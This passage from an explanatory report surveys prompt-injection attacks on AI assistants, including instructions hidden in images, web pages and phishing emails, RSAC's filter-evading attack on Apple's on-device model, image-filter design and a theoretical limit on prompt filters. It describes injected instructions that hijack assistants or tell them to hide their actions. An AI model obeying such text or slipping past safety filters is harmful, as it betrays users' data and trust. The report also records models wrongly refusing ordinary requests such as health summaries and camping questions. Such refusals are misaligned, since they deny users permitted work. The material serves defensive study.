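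Ars Technica compares these repairs to putting a barrier beside a dangerous bend instead of banking the road. The comparison fits Gemini, where researchers again used an invitation to get past Google's defences months after the company had strengthened them. It fits the fix for CoSnitch's link less well, because stopping the link from running a request by itself removes that particular cause.

### Instructions hidden in images

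In EchoLeak and the Copilot Cowork case, data leaked through an image's address, and the image's content was irrelevant. An image can also carry injected instructions, because most current assistants can read words in a photo or screenshot, and those words influence the model much as typed text does.

In 2025 Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib of the browser company Brave reported that browsers with built-in assistants could take instructions from text that the user would not notice in a screenshot. A model works from the numerical values of the pixels, so it can detect differences in shade too slight for most people to see.

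A filter that checks only text misses instructions inside a picture because the picture reaches the software as a grid of coloured points. A file name and a caption may come with it, but the filter can find nothing wrong with them. Cleaning up the web page doesn't help either. Software can detect hidden text from the size and colour specified in the page's code, but a picture has no comparable code.

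One remedy is to extract the words from each image and pass them to the text filter, but an instruction still gets through if the assistant can read it and the extraction tool cannot. The encrypted page in the Grok case exploited a similar mismatch, because Grok could read text that the check could not.

Many injections are in parts of a web page that a browser never displays, such as comments in the page's code. An assistant that sees only a screenshot of the page does not receive them.

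### Injections on public web pages

Two groups have searched the public web for injections that someone other than a researcher might have planted. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), the more detailed study, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. This sample contained 1.2 billion addresses. The study also included results from two search engines that index internet-connected machines.

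The search produced 31,206 matches. Two reviewers grouped similar matches and removed material such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, which left 15,387 injections. The Common Crawl portion was 9,676 pages, or roughly one in 124,000.

Most of the authors were not trying to rob anyone. The table shows the apparent aims, and some injections count under more than one.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
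|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mainly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, a website or a job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Of the 13 attempts at theft, nine targeted the system prompt and four targeted other secrets. In nearly four out of five cases, website operators had placed the injection on their own pages. Many seem to be protests or traps aimed at programs that collect text for AI companies. About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total.

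The researchers also tested whether the injections worked by asking 13 models to summarise pages that contained them. They used 100 different injections and presented each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs (1.6%). Small models did so in 4.2% of runs and commercial closed models in 0.6%. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

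Models followed 3.9% of the injections when they received the page as plain text and 1.1% when they received its code, which can reveal that a passage was hidden. About a fifth of the runs with page code ended in an error, often because the page was too long for the model, so part of the difference does not reflect resistance to the injections.

These figures describe crude attacks. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task, and suggest that defenders look for that pattern first. But they found the injections by searching for phrases of that kind. The search would probably have missed a page written as carefully as the EchoLeak email or the bunq transfer, or any injection inside an image. The archive also leaves out most social media and everything behind a login, including the mailboxes and calendars that researchers used to reach Copilot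 and Gemini. The count is therefore a minimum, and the low success rate may not apply to the attacks that weren't counted.

Google searched Common Crawl in a similar way and published its results in April 2026. It also found mostly pranks, attempts to deter AI systems, and promotion. A few pages tried to steal data or delete the reader's files, but these looked like experiments by individual website owners, and Google saw little sign of attackers using the stronger techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but without the underlying counts, it is hard to know whether that means dozens more pages or thousands.

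### Phishing emails aimed at people and assistants

Criminal intent is clearer in the email cases. *Threat Spotlight* (July 2025), from the email security company Barracuda, reported attacks in which ordinary-looking emails carried hidden prompts for AI assistants. On October 7, 2026, Barracuda described a campaign that used the same message to target both the recipient and the recipient's assistant.

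*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a phishing email that contained a hidden prompt injection. The visible part used a familiar trick, a locked attachment with the password in the message. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen login details or malicious software. The hidden part could make an assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent in an inbox summary, and so send users back to a message they might have overlooked.

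This attack doesn't require the assistant to have tools or access to other data. Like the bunq demonstration, it relies on the user's trust in the summary. People who are wary of strangers' emails may be less wary when their own assistant advises them to read one.

Barracuda also gave the example of an invoice with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task, which was to change a supplier's bank details. An employee who completed the task might have paid the attacker.

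Barracuda did not state how many people received the emails, and Mascellino's report does not identify anyone whose assistant repeated the false message. The finding shows that attackers are trying this, but not whether it works.

### What is known about victims

None of these disclosures identifies a person or company that lost data or money to prompt injection. Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak affected no customers is the strongest assurance, because Microsoft runs the servers involved. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited CoSnitch, but it can't inspect Microsoft's records. bunq's case was a controlled test, and Adversa AI reports only its own demonstration against Grok.

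There could easily be victims nobody knows about. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction telling Copilot not to mention it, so the user would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Varonis found that Copilot's request to the attacker's server looked like any other page request in network traffic, and that a change to Copilot's memory left no log entry that security software would flag. Someone who later learned that their password had been stolen would have little reason to connect the theft with a summary they had requested weeks earlier.

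## Prompt injection against a model on the device

The assistants in the cases above ran their models on company servers. Apple also builds a smaller language model into its operating systems, where it powers features such as Writing Tools and is available to other companies' apps. This model can process text without sending it off the phone, which protects the text from interception and from misuse on a server. But the model can still follow instructions that an outsider has put in the text. In April 2026, researchers at RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA security conference, reported hijacking the model in 76 of 100 tests.

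### What running locally changes

NowSecure (2026), which sells security testing for mobile apps, points out that running a model locally removes the risk of intercepted traffic but does not protect against malicious instructions in the data an app feeds it. An injection works because it is in the model's context window, whether the model runs on the device or in a data centre.

A local model doesn't guarantee that data stays on the device either, because the app around it usually has an internet connection even though the model may not. In one of Apple's examples, an agent for a fictional tea drinkers' network runs on the on-device model and has a tool that posts to a public feed. An injection could cause the agent to publish something private with that tool.

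Local processing makes the defender's job harder in two ways. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak on its own servers, whereas Apple had to release its fix for RSAC's attack in an operating system update, which protects only the people who install it. Attackers can also practise on their own devices, where the provider can't see them. Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) announced that macOS 27 would let people run the on-device model from the Mac's command line or from Python. This makes testing easier for app developers, and presumably also for attackers developing injections.

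### A smaller model

Apple's on-device model had about 3 billion parameters in 2025, compared with hundreds of billions for popular server-based models, according to the company's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025). Apple warned developers not to rely on the model for facts, arithmetic or code.

A small model may also be easier to hijack. The Register's *Security researchers tricked Apple Intelligence into cursing at users* (2026) and heise's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* both make this claim without giving a measurement. The web page tests by Khodayari and colleagues offer some support, since small models followed injected instructions more often than commercial closed models. But those models differed in more than size, so the gap may partly reflect differences in training.

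In June 2025 the security company CyCraft tested an early beta of macOS 26 and reported the results in *A First Look*. Apple's model and its filters together blocked 70.4% of 196 attempts to override a developer's rules. Two other small models, Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1 nano, each blocked 69.5%, and Llama 3.2-3B blocked 55.1%. Apple's lead over the first two was about two attempts, effectively a tie. CyCraft tested no large models and put its attacks in the user's prompt rather than in outside content.

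The on-device model also has a smaller context window than Apple's cloud model. Apple has given developers figures of roughly 4,000 to 8,000 tokens for the on-device model and 32,000 for the cloud model. An app can therefore give the on-device model only a few pages at a time, which limits how much private material a single injection could expose. The smaller window does little to prevent the injection itself, which may need only a few lines.

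### One model shared by many apps

Apple's operating system gives every app the same on-device model through the same interface. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* argues that this attracts both developers and attackers because they can learn one system and use it in many places.

RSAC's findings suggest that the same attack could work in several apps, but the attacker would have to get hostile content into each of them. The hijacked model could use only the data and functions that each app had given it, so an injection in a recipe app would not open the user's banking app. AppleInsider makes a stronger claim than these findings support, calling the shared model a central point of failure where one successful injection can affect many apps and the system itself at the same time.

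Sharing also helps the defender, because one operating system update can protect every app that uses the model. However, an Apple engineer confirmed in the forum thread *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning* that the model changes with operating system updates and that apps cannot choose an older version. An update that makes the model more cautious can therefore break an app whose developer has changed nothing. Apple advises developers to rerun their own tests.

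### Apple's text filters

Apple told developers in 2025 that its guardrails check the model's input, including the developer's instructions, the prompt and tool calls, as well as its output. The output check is meant to stop harmful text even when someone has written a prompt to get past the input check.

As 9to5Mac's *Researchers detail how a prompt injection attack bypassed Apple Intelligence protections* notes, Apple does not disclose exactly how this works, so RSAC had to infer the sequence from the system's behaviour:

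1. An app sends a request to the model through the operating system.
2. An input filter reads the request. If it finds unsafe content, the request fails and the model never runs.
3. Otherwise the model produces an answer, or declines to.
4. An output filter reads the answer. If it finds unsafe content, the app receives an error instead of the text.

Since the operating system runs this sequence as a single step, an app developer cannot forget to include the filters. RSAC's *Rotten Apples* reported no known way to reach the on-device model without passing through them. But Apple lets developers relax the filters for apps that rework existing text, such as news summarisers.

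The filters look for harmful subject matter, not for instructions from an outsider. An injected request to change the date of a meeting in a summary contains no violence, profanity or sexual material. CyCraft's results are consistent with this. Apple's system scored 99.5% on 2,280 jailbreak prompts, which mostly ask for something openly harmful, largely because the filters stopped the requests before the model answered. It blocked only 70.4% of the attempts to override the developer's rules.

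Even the jailbreak score depended on using a fixed set of prompts. In a separate exercise, CyCraft had another model revise its requests in response to the answers from Apple's model. In 13 of 50 runs, Apple's model eventually gave technical detail that an attacker might find useful.

### RSAC's attack on Apple Intelligence

RSAC imagined an app that uses the on-device model to process emails, web pages or PDF documents. The attacker controls some of that material, but not the phone, the app or the user's request. The attacker aims to make the app produce text that Apple's safety filters would normally block.

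This attack is harder than ordinary indirect prompt injection because the attacker must defeat the filters as well as redirect the model. RSAC used an input that made the model abandon its assigned task, and wrote the forbidden text so that the filters checked a different form of it than the user saw.

To test the attack, the researchers prepared three collections of text. One contained tasks that a developer might set, such as converting a passage to American spelling. Another contained paragraphs from random Wikipedia articles, which stood in for the legitimate part of an email or web page. The last contained offensive or harmful strings that the researchers had written. For each test, they drew a random item from each collection, hid the attack inside the Wikipedia paragraph and sent the whole prompt to Apple's model through the operating system. The attack worked in 76 of 100 tests.

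With 100 random draws, the true success rate for material of this kind is probably between about 67% and 83%. That range accounts only for sampling error, not for differences between RSAC's collections and the apps people use, whose developers may have written longer instructions or added their own checks.

In its 2025 session, Apple compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, where something gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. Layers help most when they fail on different attacks. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks. Apple's input and output filters seem to have shared a weakness, since the same disguise got the text past both.

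The Grok attack also got disguised text past a check. A check is safest when it examines the text in the form the model or the user will read.

### What the 76% figure supports

In these tests, success meant that the model returned a string the researchers had chosen. The researchers did not steal any data, and none of the 100 prompts asked the model to use a tool. The 76% success rate is good evidence that an outsider could control the model's words and get forbidden ones past Apple's filters, but it is not the probability that an attacker could have stolen someone's health records.

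Petros Efstathopoulos, RSAC's vice president of research, told The Register that the team had verified that the technique could go beyond text output and add a new entry to the user's contacts. An attacker could store their own number under "mom", for example, so that later calls or messages from that number would seem to come from the user's mother. RSAC has not published a success rate for this action.

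RSAC also suggests that an attacker might reach the fitness and health data in SmartGym, an exercise app, or family videos in VLLO, a video editor. That would require the app to meet all three conditions of the lethal trifecta, and an app that uses Apple's model does not necessarily meet them.

RSAC acknowledges that the damage depends on what the developer has connected to the model and on any further defences in the app. If an app only displays a summary, the attacker can insult or mislead the user. The bunq case showed how serious a misleading message can be inside an app the user trusts. If the app can also change the calendar or send messages, the attacker may be able to do those things too.

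### How many people were exposed

RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and more than 1 million people were already using apps that could expose them to the attack. The Register mistakenly reported the upper figure as a number of apps.

The researchers called their calculation rough. They counted the App Store reviews for each app that Apple had publicly identified by September 2025 as using the on-device model. They assumed that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write a review, which gave them a range for total downloads. Then they estimated how many of those downloads were recent enough to be versions that use Apple's model.

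The range is wide mostly because of the assumption about what share of customers write reviews. An app with 1,000 reviews would have 20,000 customers if 5% of them wrote one, and 200,000 if 0.5% did.

The estimate could be too low because it leaves out apps that Apple had not highlighted. It could also be too high because it counts everyone who uses a highlighted app, even if the app gives the model only text that the user has written. An outsider would have no obvious way to attack those users. RSAC's larger figure, at least 200 million devices in December 2025, counts hardware that could run Apple Intelligence, whether or not the owner used a vulnerable app.

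RSAC saw no evidence that criminals had used the attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because prompts to a local model do not normally pass through a server where Apple or outside researchers could look for attacks.

### Apple's fix and iOS 27

RSAC reported the attack to Apple on October 15, 2025, and Apple released protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on March 24, 2026. Before these updates, users could do little except avoid apps that combined the on-device model with sensitive data. Apple also reviewed RSAC's technical article before publication.

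According to Efstathopoulos, the update stops the attack RSAC developed. Apple has not published details of what it changed and did not answer The Register's questions. The details matter because a filter that recognises this particular disguise would leave the model just as likely to follow instructions in outside text, while training the model not to follow them might also help against other attacks. Efstathopoulos expects models to get better at recognising injections but described the problem as a game of cat and mouse.

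In June 2026, Apple told developers that iOS 27 would bring an on-device model rebuilt from the ground up, with better logic and tool use. RSAC's 76% figure comes from the model and filters in iOS 26, so it can't serve as an estimate for iOS 27. It also can't serve as an estimate for Google's Gemini Nano or the small models that Microsoft builds into Windows, which have their own training and safeguards.

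The new model also accepts images. An Apple engineer said in the versioning thread that adding a picture to a request does not move it to a different model, so the on-device model reads the picture itself. An app that once passed the model only the text of an email can now include a photo or screenshot, which could contain a hidden injection. Apple's 2025 description of its filters predates this feature and covers only text.

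Apps on iOS 27 can also switch models partway through a task. In Apple's demonstration, a crafts app analyses photos with the on-device model and then passes the whole conversation to the larger cloud model. NowSecure warns that an injection in this shared history passes to each later stage. A hostile instruction that the small model did not follow could therefore reach a more capable model with better tools. The handover also sends the earlier conversation to a server, so that conversation loses the privacy of local processing. Apple advises developers to consider the boundary between device and server when they use the feature.

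### Wrongly refused requests

Checks that stop more forbidden text also tend to stop more harmless text. App developers have complained about this almost since Apple gave them access to the model in 2025. In the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, one developer said the filters rejected any news article about a death. Another reported errors on more than half of prompts about camping, including questions about purifying water. During one beta, the system refused to name the capital of France but responded to the same question about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. An Apple engineer apologised and said the company was working to reduce false alarms.

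More complaints followed iOS 26.4, which contained the protection against RSAC's attack. In *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update*, a developer whose app organises transcribed speech reported that refusals had risen from almost none to about 30% of requests. In *26.4 Foundation Model rejects most topics*, another said that an app for exploring news topics now failed even on "MIT Innovation".

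The timing suggests that the security fix may have caused the refusals, but no published evidence shows that it did. Apple says it adjusted the filters in 26.4 to produce fewer false alarms. Both accounts could be true, since Apple may have loosened its filters while the model became more cautious. The error in the first thread is the one apps receive when the model itself declines a request, and a filter produces a different error.

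The same distinction appears in a complaint about health data. In *Foundation Models*, the developer of a health app described a feature that writes short summaries of the user's own glucose readings and menstrual cycle. It had worked on iOS 26 since early 2026, but on the second beta of iOS 27 every request was refused, with the same device, code and prompts. Two separately built features failed in the same way, and relaxing the filters made no difference, so the developer concluded that the model was refusing, rather than the filters. The developer of a journaling app reported similar trouble with the beta, though that app worked normally on iOS 26.

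Some of these failures may have been ordinary faults in unfinished software. In *Foundation Models are broken in iOS 27 Beta*, a developer testing the fourth beta found that the model searched for nonexistent tools and printed its reasoning before its answers. Other refusals look more like the result of a crude content check. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer reported that the system blocked a question about the snooker player Judd Trump, presumably because of his surname.

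A wrongful block can do harm when the subject is sensitive. In *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, a developer described an app that asks the model whether a user seems to be in deep distress, so that it can show information about crisis support. The filters often blocked the request, which left the app without an answer to act on. The words suggesting self-harm that the app needs the model to detect can also trigger the filter.

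Complaints continued after the public release of iOS 27, although those posted to Apple's *Foundation Models* forum in September and October 2026 mainly concern the company's cloud model. One app failed to get explanations of well-known songs, including Elton John's "Tiny Dancer", though an identical request sometimes succeeded moments later. Another could not extract the names and depths of sunken warships from Wikipedia articles, and all 14 retries failed.

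People post on these forums because something has gone wrong, so their reports can't be used to estimate how often Apple's models refuse legitimate requests. One developer responded to the 26.4 update by switching the affected features to a model of their own, and another had earlier considered using a downloaded model whenever Apple's filters blocked a request. Such a replacement may have weaker filters or none, in which case Apple's stricter checks would leave that app's users with less protection.

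## Why a check on the prompt can miss a forbidden image

Apple's filters for its on-device model read text and block it if it is harmful. An image generator is harder to guard because it turns a description into a picture, so a filter that reads only the description can misjudge the picture even when the user isn't trying to get around the filter. A forbidden image is one that the provider's policy prohibits, so one product may refuse a picture that another allows.

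### Types of image filter

The simplest image safety filter is ordinary software that refuses any prompt containing a word on a banned list. The same prompt always gets the same result, which makes the filter easy to audit, but it checks only words, so a prompt with no banned words can still produce a forbidden image. The filter also ignores context, so it treats a surgeon and a pornographer the same way if they use the same term.

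A prompt classifier is a model that judges the prompt as a whole. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) describes a common design. The classifier turns the prompt *p* into an embedding, *f*(*p*), which is a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then compares this embedding with those of a fixed set of forbidden concepts, and refuses the prompt if, for any forbidden concept *c*,

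distance(*f*(*p*), *f*(*c*)) < τ

The developer chooses the threshold τ. A larger τ catches more indirect descriptions of a forbidden subject, but also more innocent prompts on related subjects. Other prompt classifiers are full language models that apply a written policy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes checks of this kind that run before a request reaches the generator.

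A language model that rewrites the user's prompt for the image generator can also act as a filter, by leaving out a forbidden element or declining to write a description. OpenAI's 2023 *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists both ChatGPT's refusals to write some image prompts and separate prompt classifiers as safeguards. Unlike a classifier, a rewriting model can change the prompt so that the user gets a permitted picture instead of a refusal.

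Developers can also build limits into the generator itself. They can remove certain pictures from its training data, adjust the finished model so that it no longer draws a particular subject, or steer it away from that subject while it draws. This leaves no separate check to get past, but it can damage the generator. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a benchmark of 6,432 prompts that ask for risky images, tried nine such methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older open model. One method, MACE, cut the share of explicit sexual prompts that produced a risky picture from 97.6% to 19.0%, but a standard score for how well pictures match their prompts fell from 31.0 to 25.1. Another, TRCE, cut the sexual share to 3.2% with almost no loss on that score. But 40.1% of prompts about illegal activities still produced a risky picture, which suggests that suppressing one subject does little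 to suppress another.

The last type is a picture classifier, an output filter that examines the finished image. OpenAI uses a model that can read both text and images, which OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies. The model also examines any photo the user supplies.

A watermark such as SynthID does not stop a forbidden picture from reaching the user, so it is not a filter. OpenAI's system card describes SynthID and C2PA metadata, a standard label in the image file, separately from the checks that block pictures.

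### The gap between checker and generator

The harm a provider wants to prevent is usually in the image, but a prompt check runs before the image exists, so it has to predict what the generator will draw. It generally does this with a different model, trained on different examples for a different task, and the two models will sometimes interpret the same words differently. The checker will therefore pass some prompts that produce forbidden images, and it may also refuse some that would have produced harmless ones.

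This argument shows that some errors are likely, but not how many. A very good checker might make few.

Even a checker that interpreted every prompt perfectly would be uncertain about the result, because most generators start from random noise and produce a different image each time from the same words. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* reports how often prompts from several existing safety collections led to a risky image. Prompts from one collection of 4,703, taken from a public website of AI images, produced risky pictures only 32.0% of the time. The figure for the paper's own collection was 74.1%, even though its prompts had been reworded to state the danger clearly and those that didn't work had been dropped. A filter that refused all these prompts would have blocked many harmless pictures along with the risky ones.

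The gap can also change when a provider replaces the generator and keeps the filter. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced at least one risky picture in two tries for 79.0% of the team's prompts, while HiDream, a much more capable generator, did so for 90.3%. This is probably because a better generator follows instructions more closely, including harmful ones. A prompt that was safe in practice only because the old model drew it badly may produce a harmful picture with the new one.

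The models disagree partly because much of a prompt's meaning depends on how its words are used together. Harmless words can combine to describe a forbidden scene, and many words have both an innocent and a sexual sense. A word list can't account for either. A classifier can, but it learned from examples that people had labelled, so it tends to be weakest on kinds of harm that the labellers left out. The generator learned from a much broader collection of captioned pictures and may have picked up associations absent from the checker's training data.

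A prompt check can also miss a forbidden image because of the language of the prompt or the culture it refers to. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) found that parts of DALL·E 3 interpreted prompts differently and that its safety measures covered some languages better than others. Even a check that works well in a language can miss what an image means to the people it offends or threatens. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) compared culture-specific harmful content with a control set of other harmful content. The prompt filter passed 98.9% of the culture-specific prompts and 92.1% of the controls. The filtering was evidently lenient with both sets, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

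In other cases, the prompt lacks the information that makes a picture harmful. When a user edits a photo, most of the result comes from the photo, and a filter that reads only the prompt cannot detect who is in it. Earlier turns of a conversation can matter in the same way, since a request to change one detail of the previous picture means little on its own. Better analysis of the prompt would not help in these cases, because the check also needs the photo and the conversation. OpenAI's September 2026 system looks for malicious edits by analysing the prompt together with any photos the user supplies.

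### Whether a stronger checker would close the gap

Using a large language model for the check instead of a small classifier should help with ambiguous words, poorly covered languages and unfamiliar cultures, because the larger model is trained on far more examples of all three. It would also block fewer innocent requests, since a model that can use context can distinguish an anatomy lesson from pornography.

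A more ambitious version of this reply is to have one model both read the request and draw the picture. If the gap arises because the checker and the generator are different models, a single model might not have one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) announced image generation embedded "deep in the architecture" of its chat model, in place of the separate DALL·E generator.

*Modal Aphasia* (2025) tested whether a model of this kind applies a refusal learned in words to the pictures it draws. The researchers chose a harmless concept to stand in for a forbidden one and trained combined text-and-image models to refuse to draw it. The models refused most requests that used the concept's ordinary name, and never refused to draw the safe concepts. But when requests used a rare expression for the same concept, only one of the trained models ever refused. Training had tied the refusal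 to the concept's ordinary name and left the models able to draw it.

The models were trained for this experiment and their refusal rates varied widely between training runs, so the result doesn't measure how often ChatGPT would make this mistake. It shows that combining the two jobs in one model doesn't automatically close the gap. The researchers point out that developers can't test whether a model refuses an expression they have never thought of. OpenAI's later image systems still check the request and the picture separately.

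### A theoretical limit on prompt filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no general method can produce a fast and reliable prompt filter for every language model.

Ball and colleagues consider a capable model that the defender doesn't trust, with a filter in front of it. The defender can try prompts on the model while training the filter but can't look inside the model. The filter has to accept nearly all innocent prompts, or it could succeed by refusing everything. It also has to run significantly faster than the model. They consider this realistic because a defender with a filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead, and would still have to ask who checks the filter.

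The main theorem applies to any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. For each one, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that the filter cannot tell apart from the innocent ones. The harmful prompts make the model produce harmful output, and they take about as long to produce as the innocent ones.

The proof depends on the existence of time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic device that hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. In the best-known version, which Rivest and co-authors proposed in 1996, opening the puzzle means calculating

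*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two large prime numbers. (The expression "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*.) Whoever made the puzzle knows the two primes and can use them as a shortcut. Anyone else, as far as cryptographers know, must square a number *t* times in succession, and extra computers don't help because each squaring needs the result of the one before. If *t* is large enough, the model has time to open the puzzle and the filter does not. The filter then sees a prompt that it cannot distinguish from an ordinary one.

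Ball and colleagues also prove versions of their result for filters with much more computing power. These use weaker and more widely accepted assumptions, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker. In one version, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and the proof assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse). In the other, the model has a public key, available even to the filter, and the proof assumes that public-key encryption is possible. In both versions, any filter that runs in polynomial time fails, which covers practically any program that someone could feasibly run.

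These theorems show that models exist for which filtering fails, but not how often a filter fails in everyday use. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof is contrived. It opens cryptographic puzzles, which real image generators don't do. The main theorem would hold whether a prompt filter caught 99.9% of the forbidden requests people really make or only half. It also concerns language models, so applying it to image generators is an analogy, though a fairly close one, since both cases involve a fast check on the input of a more powerful system.

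Ball and colleagues defend contrived examples by citing the history of computer security. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum, a system for automatic financial contracts, that had looked like a theoretical edge case. That is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but it doesn't make any particular failure of an image filter more likely. In practice, a provider can't assume that its prompt filter is safe just because filtering is powerful in general. It has to show that the filter works on its own generator and its own users' requests.

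The condition on speed may also be less likely to hold for images than for text. A model that judges requests doesn't have to be able to draw, so a provider could give the checker a much better understanding of language than the generator has without making the generator redundant. The main obstacle is the time and cost of each check. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the faster of its two models makes a low-quality image in as little as six seconds, and a check that took as long would double the wait.

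### Checking the picture as well

If the harm lies in the picture, the provider can check the picture after it is generated. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares this approach with checking the prompt, and the comparison is unusually direct. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, had the system generate images from them, and used an automated grader to decide which images broke the company's policy. It then recorded whether the prompt check and the picture check would each have caught those images. It tested both the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons about the request before generating the image.

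| Mode | Forbidden images | Caught by prompt check | Caught by picture check | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 685 | 77.2% | 87.3% | 96.1% |
| Thinking | 464 | 47.8% | 76.9% | 87.5% |

In standard mode, the prompt check missed 156 forbidden images, and the picture check caught 129 of them. The prompt check was still worth having, because it caught 60 images that the picture check missed. In total, 3.9% of the images got past both checks, compared with about 2.9% if the checks had failed independently, so they had only some of their weaknesses in common.

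The prompt check's figure is low in thinking mode probably because the model dealt with many of the more obvious requests itself, leaving the check with fewer, harder ones. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a forbidden request into a safe one, and 6.7% of its test images broke the policy, compared with 22.0% in standard mode.

These percentages also depend on OpenAI's grader. If the grader and the picture check tend to miss the same kinds of image, the test didn't count those images as forbidden, and the true detection rate is lower than reported.

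*T2I-RiskyPrompt* found the opposite ranking, with prompt filters preventing more risky pictures than picture filters. Without any filter, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a risky picture for 79.0% of the paper's prompts. A word list reduced this to 11.9% and a prompt classifier to 17.0%, while two picture classifiers reduced it only to 66.2% and 51.0%. All four together reduced it to 8.9%.

The text filters had an easy task because the researchers had reworded their prompts to state the risky content plainly and had written their word list to cover the benchmark's own categories. The picture classifiers were older models with a narrow purpose. One of them, built to detect sexual images, cut the rate for explicit pornography from 97.6% to 17.2% but barely changed the rate for pictures of politicians. Prompt checks seem to work well when users state openly what they want. For less obvious requests,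 a picture check trained on the relevant kind of harm adds a good deal.

Image filters also have uneven coverage. In *CuRSE-Bench*, adding an image filter to the prompt filter made little difference for culture-specific content. On average across five generators, 96.3% of that content still got through, compared with 88.1% of the control set. A filter that lacks the relevant cultural knowledge can't tell from the pixels alone why an image is offensive.

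A more troubling example is the classifier OpenAI released in November 2026 to detect images of child sexual abuse. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that it correctly flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. OpenAI evaluated the classifier on material from past cases, so the same gap may not appear when it checks newly generated pictures. Other developers of such classifiers publish no comparable figures, so it is impossible to tell whether theirs do better.

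Ball and colleagues also prove that even an output filter with more computing power than the model can fail to distinguish harmful output from safe output. But they accept that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise, and many forbidden pictures are recognisable on sight. The theorem is more relevant when the harm depends on something that isn't visible. For instance, a diagram of a laboratory procedure may be dangerous only if it is accurate. When OpenAI tested whether its generator could produce such images, it asked a bioweapons expert to assess them.

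### Innocent requests at scale

Any of these filters can be made stricter, but it will then block more innocent requests. When forbidden requests are rare, the number of innocent requests blocked can be surprisingly large, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a provider receives 10 million image requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is forbidden. Its filter catches 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the permitted ones.

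| | Forbidden | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9,500 | 99,900 | 109,400 |
| Allowed | 500 | 9,890,100 | 9,890,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

The filter misses 500 forbidden requests and blocks 99,900 innocent ones. Only 9,500 of its 109,400 blocks, about 9%, are correct. A blocked request is therefore much more likely to be innocent than forbidden, even though the filter classifies about 99% of all requests correctly.

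The general formula for the share of correct blocks is

π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

where π is the share of requests that are forbidden, *r* is the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* is the share of innocent requests that it wrongly blocks. With a small π, the result depends mostly on *f*. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% would leave the share of correct blocks at about 9%. Cutting wrongful blocks from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

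This also complicates the case for adding a picture check. Suppose the check caught all 500 remaining forbidden requests but wrongly blocked 1% of the innocent ones. It would add almost 99,000 wrongful blocks, roughly doubling the total.

A provider can't use a test made up largely of attacks to estimate how often it will frustrate ordinary users. In OpenAI's standard-mode test, 22% of the images were forbidden because the company had written the prompts to produce such images. If 22% of requests in the invented example were forbidden, about 96% of the filter's blocks would be correct.

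Ten million is a small number for a large provider. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that people were making 4 billion images a week with its tools, or about 10 million every 25 minutes. The error rates in the example are invented, so they can't be used to estimate how many requests OpenAI wrongly refuses.

Image generators sometimes wrongly refuse requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, found that OpenAI's gpt-image-2 refused to draw a map for a fictional escape from a mental hospital. Earlier systems could be much stricter. *CuRe* (2025), a study of how well generators depict different cultures, obtained only 33.5% of the pictures of people and 78.5% of the art that it requested from DALL·E 3, and attributes the shortfall to the built-in filters. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 98.8% and 95.2%. DALL·E 3 supplied at least 94%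 of the images in each of the other four categories, such as food and architecture, so an overall refusal rate would have hidden how often requests for pictures of people failed.

### Three difficult requests

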